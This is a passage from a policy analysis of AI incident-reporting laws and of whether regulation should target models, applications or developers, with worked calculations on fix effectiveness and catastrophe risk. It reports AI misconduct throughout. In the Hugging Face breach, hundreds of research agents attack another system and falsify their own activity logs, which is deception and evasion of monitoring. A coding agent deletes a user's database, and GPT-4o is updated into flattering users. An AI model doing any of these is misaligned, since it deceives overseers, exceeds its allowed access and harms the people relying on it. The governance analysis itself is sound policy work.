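| *Mata v. Avianca* | Law firm's process | Law firm's process | The law firm | Court rules on filings |
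| Williams's arrest | Police process | Police process | Detroit police | Civil-rights law and the 2024 settlement |
| Robodebt | Government process | Government process | Australian government | Social-security law |

AI-specific laws require something close to the missing control in only two of these cases. The EU ban gives the operator of an image editor a strong reason to block sexualised edits of real people, and SB 243 requires a procedure for conversations about suicide. In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, SB 53 required OpenAI to have a plan but didn't specify the network isolation or restricted web access that would have prevented the harm.

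A law that reaches an incident doesn't necessarily prevent it. Federal rules already required the lawyers in *Mata* to make a reasonable inquiry before signing the filing, and Robodebt was unlawful when the Australian government introduced it. Stronger enforcement or earlier legal advice might have helped more in both cases than another prohibition.

### Harms that fall between the laws

Coding agents that delete data are the clearest gap. The Replit deletion caused no physical injury and far less than $1 billion in property damage, so none of the three state laws would have required anyone to report it. An agent that mistakenly sent a stranger $441,000 in cryptocurrency would have had to lose over 2,200 times as much to reach that threshold. The EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't include general coding work either.

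Compensation is uncertain too. The new EU liability directive covers destroyed data, but not data used for professional purposes, and only individuals can claim. American courts often refuse product-liability claims for purely financial losses, so a business has to rely on its contract, and software contracts commonly cap what the supplier has to pay. A startup that loses its customer records may therefore have no practical way to recover the cost, even if it has a good argument that someone else was at fault.

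Some deployers fall outside the state laws even when their products cause serious harm. A company that builds a medical scribe on another firm's model isn't a frontier developer, however many clinics it serves. If the scribe's error injured a patient, health and liability law might apply, but SB 53 would not. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must report critical incidents to California, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

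SB 53 also has a gap for people who modify open models. It counts the computing power a developer has itself used, so someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards with a short training run doesn't become a frontier developer. Most nudify tools fall even further below the threshold, because they run on image models that probably took far less computing power to train.

The duties also depend heavily on whether a model is released. Developers must publish a transparency report when they make a model available to others, but the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was for internal use only. Large developers must regularly send California a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that if a law sets no minimum standard for such assessments,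 a company can reduce what it must report by assessing less.

### What companies have to report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists only China, the EU, California and South Korea as having mandatory incident reporting specific to general-purpose AI in November 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted such requirements. The table compares the American and European duties.

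| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Frontier developers | Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | January 2027 |
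| EU Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| EU Act, high-risk systems | Providers | National authorities | 2 to 15 days | In practice, with the postponed high-risk rules |

All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 72-hour period in New York and Illinois starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for a full investigation before reporting. For high-risk systems, the EU deadline depends on the harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents.

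These deadlines would matter in a case like the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had documented at least 29 days before it told the Australian agency. That delay is almost twice California's limit. But a deadline applies only if the incident meets the law's definition, and a report to California wouldn't necessarily have reached Australia.

### Why California didn't require a report on Hugging Face

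The three states define a "critical safety incident" identically, and Arnold and Llerena tested the Hugging Face breach against each part of the definition. Three of its four categories require actual harm:

- death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model.

The breach fits none of these. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

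In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the agents might just have been using every available means to solve the task. The case for deception is now stronger. Mission Local, describing METR's August report, writes that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the exercise to measure hacking, not deception.

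That leaves catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest requirement to meet. The agents' conduct resembled two kinds listed in the law, an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. But the damage was small, and a regulator would have to explain how the conduct made a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion materially more likely. The state decided that the incident did not meet this standard, though one could argue that 700 agents joining an attack is good evidence of the added risk.

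At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reading of a law written for disasters. But under the law's definition, a developer must judge how dangerous an incident was before the state has the information to check that judgment. The main purpose of reporting is to gather that information.

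Even if an incident had been reportable, California officials couldn't have used the required form to identify the layer at fault. The form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, but not the system prompt, the agent's permissions or earlier warnings. California also keeps individual reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

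State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener had an interest in this argument because he was running for Congress when he made it, and an annual audit might not have found the weak isolation in time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California after the breach to strengthen SB 53. SB 53's reporting threshold has not prevented the state attorney general from opening an investigation into the breach.

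OpenAI did notify the EU of the breach, but that doesn't prove it was legally obliged to, since the Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed is more specific and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

### GovAI's proposals

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU. Several would have changed what outsiders learned about the 2026 laboratory incidents.

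The first two would widen what companies must report. One adds near misses, such as the UK institute's test. The other adds incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches whether or not the models had been released. But a broad reporting duty could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short initial notice, followed by a full report once the company has dealt with the problem or when officials ask for one.

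GovAI's third proposal is an independent investigation of every sufficiently serious incident or near miss. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach depended on OpenAI's permission and did not cover the company's safeguards, which mattered most for deciding where OpenAI could have stopped the breach. Neither the American state laws nor the EU Act guarantees an investigation with wider access. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier proposed a permanent agency to do this work.

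Two more proposals concern evidence. One would require developers to make it easier to trace an agent to the company running it, and the other would specify in law which records developers must keep. With better tracing, Hugging Face could have learned sooner whose agents had attacked it, although the simplest methods may fail if an agent hides its identity. Required records would help with incidents that a company discovers only when it searches past runs.

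The sixth proposal is to test "safe harbours", which protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. The seventh would make developers plan how to fix a failure, have regulators check that they did so, and spread the lessons across the industry. Wei and Heim's study of nine safety-critical industries suggests that these aims can conflict, and few systems achieve both. Systems for learning from mistakes depend on people volunteering information, which they are less likely to do if the same agency can fine them.

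Aviation separates incident reporting from enforcement. NASA collects confidential reports but doesn't regulate airlines, and the NTSB investigates accidents but can't punish anyone. Wei and Heim find that this independence makes companies and staff more willing to cooperate. California partly does the same under SB 53, since its emergency office receives the reports and only the attorney general can sue. But the office may pass reports to other agencies, and the law doesn't promise leniency to a company that reports its own mistake.

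Independent investigators would also need the right to see logs, interview staff and publish findings that the company dislikes. The NTSB had these powers when it investigated Uber's crash. That is how the public learned that Uber had disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving, and that it rarely checked footage of its operators. A voluntary account from the company might have disclosed the braking decision, which was defensible engineering, but left out how rarely it checked the footage.

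## Does the evidence favour regulating models or applications?

Most proposed AI laws regulate how people use an AI system, the model that runs it, or the company that develops the most powerful models. Advocates of each approach make claims about how AI causes harm, so well-documented incidents are a partial test of their arguments.

### Safety depends on context

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks the reader into opening a malicious page or file. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and include a link. The model has no access to the page behind the link, so it could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing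 to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend putting most defences against misuse outside the model, such as in scanners that check incoming mail.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this argument mainly to misuse, and less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They also make exceptions for outputs that are harmful in any context, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A model can't tell whether the person in a photograph has agreed to a nude image, but they consider refusing to generate any nudes a reasonable trade-off, unlike refusing to write any emails.

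Context matters for AI agents too. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. After Anthropic improved the model and its oversight, it did much better in the company's own offices. But in the Wall Street Journal's offices it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and bought live fish. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that certification before release can't cover tools that don't exist yet, and that regulators should rely on continuous evaluation in real use.

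Li and colleagues concluded from their 499 incidents that effective governance is "necessarily application-specific". They reasoned that generative AI harms different people than older AI does, and that text generators fail in different ways from image generators. Those differences call for different rules, but they are weak evidence for leaving models alone, because whether a system produces text or images depends largely on its model. Li and colleagues also suggested considering access restrictions on open models and tracking their downstream use, because so many nudify tools run on them.

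California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar case for looking at use when he vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of large systems, while ignoring whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Most nudify tools run on comparatively small image models, which supports his warning. But Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed SB 53, which, like SB 1047, applies only above a computing threshold.

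a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but it doesn't dictate how to make hammers. The firm is a venture capital investor in AI companies, so it would benefit from lighter rules on developers. Its comparison suits a scammer with a voice-cloning tool. It doesn't suit a coding agent that deletes its owner's database, and most of the incidents with real-world harm in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* involved no attacker.

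*Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, the International Center for Law & Economics' review of US state bills, finds that most don't regulate how developers build AI systems.

### One fix for many products

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues for regulating the most capable models. Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose models the rules would probably have covered. The paper argues that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, even after release, for example when users connect a model to new tools. It adds that safeguards against misuse are unreliable and that models can spread quickly. In 2023, Meta's LLaMA model leaked online within a week of its release to selected researchers.

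A law on hospitals or power stations can't restrain a criminal who has downloaded such a model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed safety standards for developers, reporting duties that let regulators see what companies are developing, and possibly licences. They still thought rules for particular sectors were valuable, and conceded that whether an action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that developers can't see.

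The Hugging Face breach supports the warning about unexpected behaviour. OpenAI didn't foresee that hundreds of agents would coordinate an attack through a message board, and a law on hospitals or hiring would not have applied to an internal test. The nudify tools support the case for regulating models less well, because a rule about training does little to control open models that other people can retrain.

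Another argument for regulating models is that one fix can reach many products. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of stopping agents from reproducing sensitive training data. The model's developer can do this more reliably than the companies that build on the model could with their own overlapping safeguards. Market concentration strengthens this argument. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three providers.

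Defects can spread just as widely. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users took about a day to roll out in a product with roughly 500 million weekly users. Gardhouse and colleagues also caution that some risks arise only from a particular combination of model, tools and setting, which the model's developer can't fully anticipate.

Writing separate rules for every use of a general-purpose model would be hard. A witness quoted on openparliament.ca, which publishes Canadian parliamentary debates, compared this to a losing game of whac-a-mole, though he was referring only to the more extreme risks.

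Deployers also can't inspect how a developer trained the model they use. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes earlier research on the "accountability horizon", the point in the supply chain beyond which companies can see little because they have no contracts with the firms there. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that users know best how they will use a system, but may not know about failures that others have found further up the chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that owning a deployed system doesn't in itself make a company responsible for layers it can't control.

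This argument is strong in cases like the GPT-4o update, where the causes included a reward signal that no customer could see. It is weaker for most tooling cases, because a company can block an agent's access to its live database without knowing anything about the model's training.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose making large AI developers the main target of regulation, instead of models or uses. They argue that a computing threshold is a poor measure of a model's danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold.

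Computing-power thresholds are also hard to apply, because it is unclear whether the total should include a failed training run or the computing power used to generate training data. A law triggered by dangerous behaviour would avoid this problem, but it would give developers a reason not to look for that behaviour.

Rules on use can burden far more people than rules on models. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required companies to write impact assessments for AI that materially affected someone's access to a job. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill could have covered an employer that advertised a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post.

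Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as one example, a law that applies to any company spending more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. The law could cover all the company's risky activities, including security, staff vetting and internal use of models. They compare this to banking, where a failure in the bank's own processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. By contrast, a manufacturer's actions don't usually make a medicine riskier after it leaves the factory.

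The Hugging Face breach fits this proposal well. It involved an internal model, agents working together and warnings that staff misjudged, and none of these depends on a model's size or its customers.

Most of the other incidents fit less well. OpenAI or xAI controlled the earliest layer in seven of the sixteen incidents compared above, and both companies almost certainly spend enough to qualify. But some of the seven were ordinary product failures, such as shared ChatGPT conversations appearing in search results, and a regime for extreme risks would probably not address those. It would not cover Air Canada or Detroit's police.

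Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this. They don't want company-level rules to replace all others, and they leave aside narrower systems such as face recognition. They expect courts to deal with companies that split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They admit that they have no very good answer to a harder problem, which would arise if many smaller developers acquired dangerous abilities.

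The US executive branch is actively considering company-level regulation, according to Lawfare. The proposal would create a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Critics worry that the companies would capture it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants an enforceable federal framework. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments. The Hugging Face breach supports the first point, since SB 53 left decisions about isolating the tests to OpenAI.

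### Who could prevent the harm, and whom should the law oblige?

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that laws and voluntary frameworks for frontier AI share many required practices, such as assessing and reducing risks, but differ on what to govern. Part of the disagreement comes from treating the layer at which a control could have prevented a harm as if it settled who should have a legal duty to prevent it.

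Of the sixteen incidents, nine had tooling or the interface as their earliest layer. Six of these nine are not evidence for regulating deployers instead of developers, because the company in control had also developed the AI: the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, the shared ChatGPT conversations, Grok's image editor, Tesla's Autopilot and Uber's test car.

The line between model and product is blurred. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filters in the product. The paper treats a precise boundary as useful only for preventing duties from being left unassigned.

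A duty on the provider can make a deployer's tools safer. For example, a law could require companies that make coding agents to sell them with read-only access to live databases by default. Customers could still switch the protection off, as Uber did with the Volvo's emergency braking, but those who kept the default would be protected.

A duty on the deployer can create demand for better models. If a clinic had to compensate patients for false entries in their records, it would have a reason to choose an AI scribe that invented less. The scribe's vendor would then want a more accurate model from its supplier. This works only if buyers can tell good models from bad ones and have a real choice. A small clinic has little bargaining power when three providers supply most of the market, though published test results would help it choose.

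Gardhouse and colleagues describe a recent change to the EU Act that addresses part of this information problem. If a company adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use, the original provider must tell that company about known limitations and failures. The duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in this way. That exception is reasonable for a provider that means it, but it also lets a provider avoid the duty by adding the restriction to its terms while expecting customers to ignore it.

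Some useful duties fit neither category. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. A host can review hundreds of requests from one account after the event, which reveals more about the user's purpose than a single request does. In Calabresi's terms, the host may be the cheapest cost avoider even if it neither trained the model nor built the product. The duty wouldn't cover people who run an open model on their own computers.

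*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, recommends choosing the layer case by case rather than always favouring one. The incidents support this, but legislators still need a way to compare the options.

### When would a model fix prevent more harm?

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose that a model fix prevents a share m of some harm in every product. An application fix prevents a larger share, a, but only where deployers adopt it. If adopters account for a share s of the harm, the application fix prevents a × s of the total. The two fixes are equally effective when

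s = m / a

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, the best of the five main models caused harm roughly 45% less often than the worst, so m can be set at 45%. If the application fix prevents 90% of harm wherever deployers use it, the break-even share is 0.45 / 0.90, or 50%. The application fix would prevent 27% of all harm if adopters accounted for 30% of it, which is less than the model fix's 45%, but it would prevent 72% if adopters accounted for 80%.

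Without a legal duty, adoption could easily be too low. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature approach to governing autonomous agents. If only those businesses adopted the fix, and they caused a fifth of the harm, the fix would prevent only 18% of the total. It could prevent even less, because the most careful companies are likely to adopt a fix first and probably cause less harm already.

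A fix can also reach almost every user when one company controls the product. Tesla's recall update reached almost 99% of the affected cars, though it's unclear how many crashes it prevented. A legislator should therefore ask who would have to act, as well as which layer the fix belongs to. If the provider of a popular coding agent builds in a safeguard, thousands of customers don't each have to be persuaded to add it themselves.

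A model fix may not cover every provider either. If a law covered only the three largest providers, and they accounted for 80% of the harm, the model fix would prevent 36% of the total instead of 45%. The application fix would then break even at 40%.

A legislator can also regulate both. If the model fix covers everyone and s is 50%, either fix alone would prevent 45% of the harm. If the two fixes also work independently, together they would leave 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, and so prevent about 70%. The gain from combining them would be smaller if both tended to stop the same incidents.

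### Harms without precedent

The break-even calculation works for harms that happen often enough to measure. Anderljung and colleagues are more worried about harms that haven't happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped design. Could the record of past incidents show that such events are too unlikely to matter?

A second illustrative calculation suggests not. Suppose a catastrophe is a single AI incident that causes at least $100 billion in direct damage, excluding falls in share prices. None of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected is known to have done so. If every incident had the same independent probability p of being a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^9,001. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of about 3/9,001, or 1 in 3,000, which is roughly the 95% upper bound on p. Statisticians call the shortcut of dividing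 3 by the number of trials without an event the rule of three.

At that upper bound, catastrophes would add about $33 million to the expected damage from each incident ($100 billion divided by 3,000). If an ordinary incident cost $100,000 on average, more than 99% of the expected damage would come from catastrophes. The true probability of a catastrophe could be far lower, or zero.

Catastrophes would add less than the ordinary damage only if p were below 1 in a million. By the rule of three, establishing that would take about 3 million incidents without a catastrophe. The OECD monitor adds about 23 incidents and hazards a day, so even if every one counted, collecting 3 million would take more than 350 years.

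Even the bound of 1 in 3,000 depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that incidents are independent, but many products run on the same few models, so one defect could affect thousands of them at once. The second is that old and new systems are equally dangerous. A deepfake tool or a driver-assistance system can do serious harm, but it can't plan a cyberattack. If only 300 of the 9,001 incidents involved systems capable of causing a catastrophe, the bound would rise to 1 in 100.

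Those capabilities keep growing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Incidents from 2023 are almost no help in estimating how often a system like that would cause a disaster.

The databases are also biased in the other direction, because they miss most small harms but would be unlikely to miss a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe per actual harm is therefore lower than the probability per recorded incident. This doesn't remove the main difficulty, because nobody knows how many small harms go unrecorded or how many of them involve the most capable systems.

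None of this is evidence that a catastrophe is likely. An argument based only on the size of an imagined disaster could justify almost any precaution, so the case for new rules has to rest on evidence such as near misses and tests of what models can do.

For biological weapons, some of that evidence favours action on models. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that the only way to guarantee a model wouldn't help bioterrorists was to make it refuse to assist with any bioengineering. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments weaken that argument, because removing narrow knowledge from the training data barely affected their models' general abilities. But Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, grow the pathogen and spread it. Controls on those steps would help even if a dangerous model were freely available.

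The developer is the more natural target of regulation when a model deceives people or attacks other systems on its own. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such tendencies would come from training, and that users could do little to detect them and might themselves be the victims. Developers can also isolate a model before anyone outside the company has access to it, though OpenAI did not do so effectively in July 2026.

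Insurers also have to handle both frequent losses and rare disasters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends ordinary insurance for most failures of AI agents and separate arrangements for catastrophes, possibly including a mutual insurer for frontier developers and government backstops. Legislators could divide the problem similarly. Frequent harms such as deleted databases justify duties on whoever controls the product, and better incident records could show whether those duties work. Duties to prevent catastrophes belong mainly with the few companies that develop the most capable models. Regulators would have to judge these duties by tests and inspections, because they can't wait for enough catastrophes to count.
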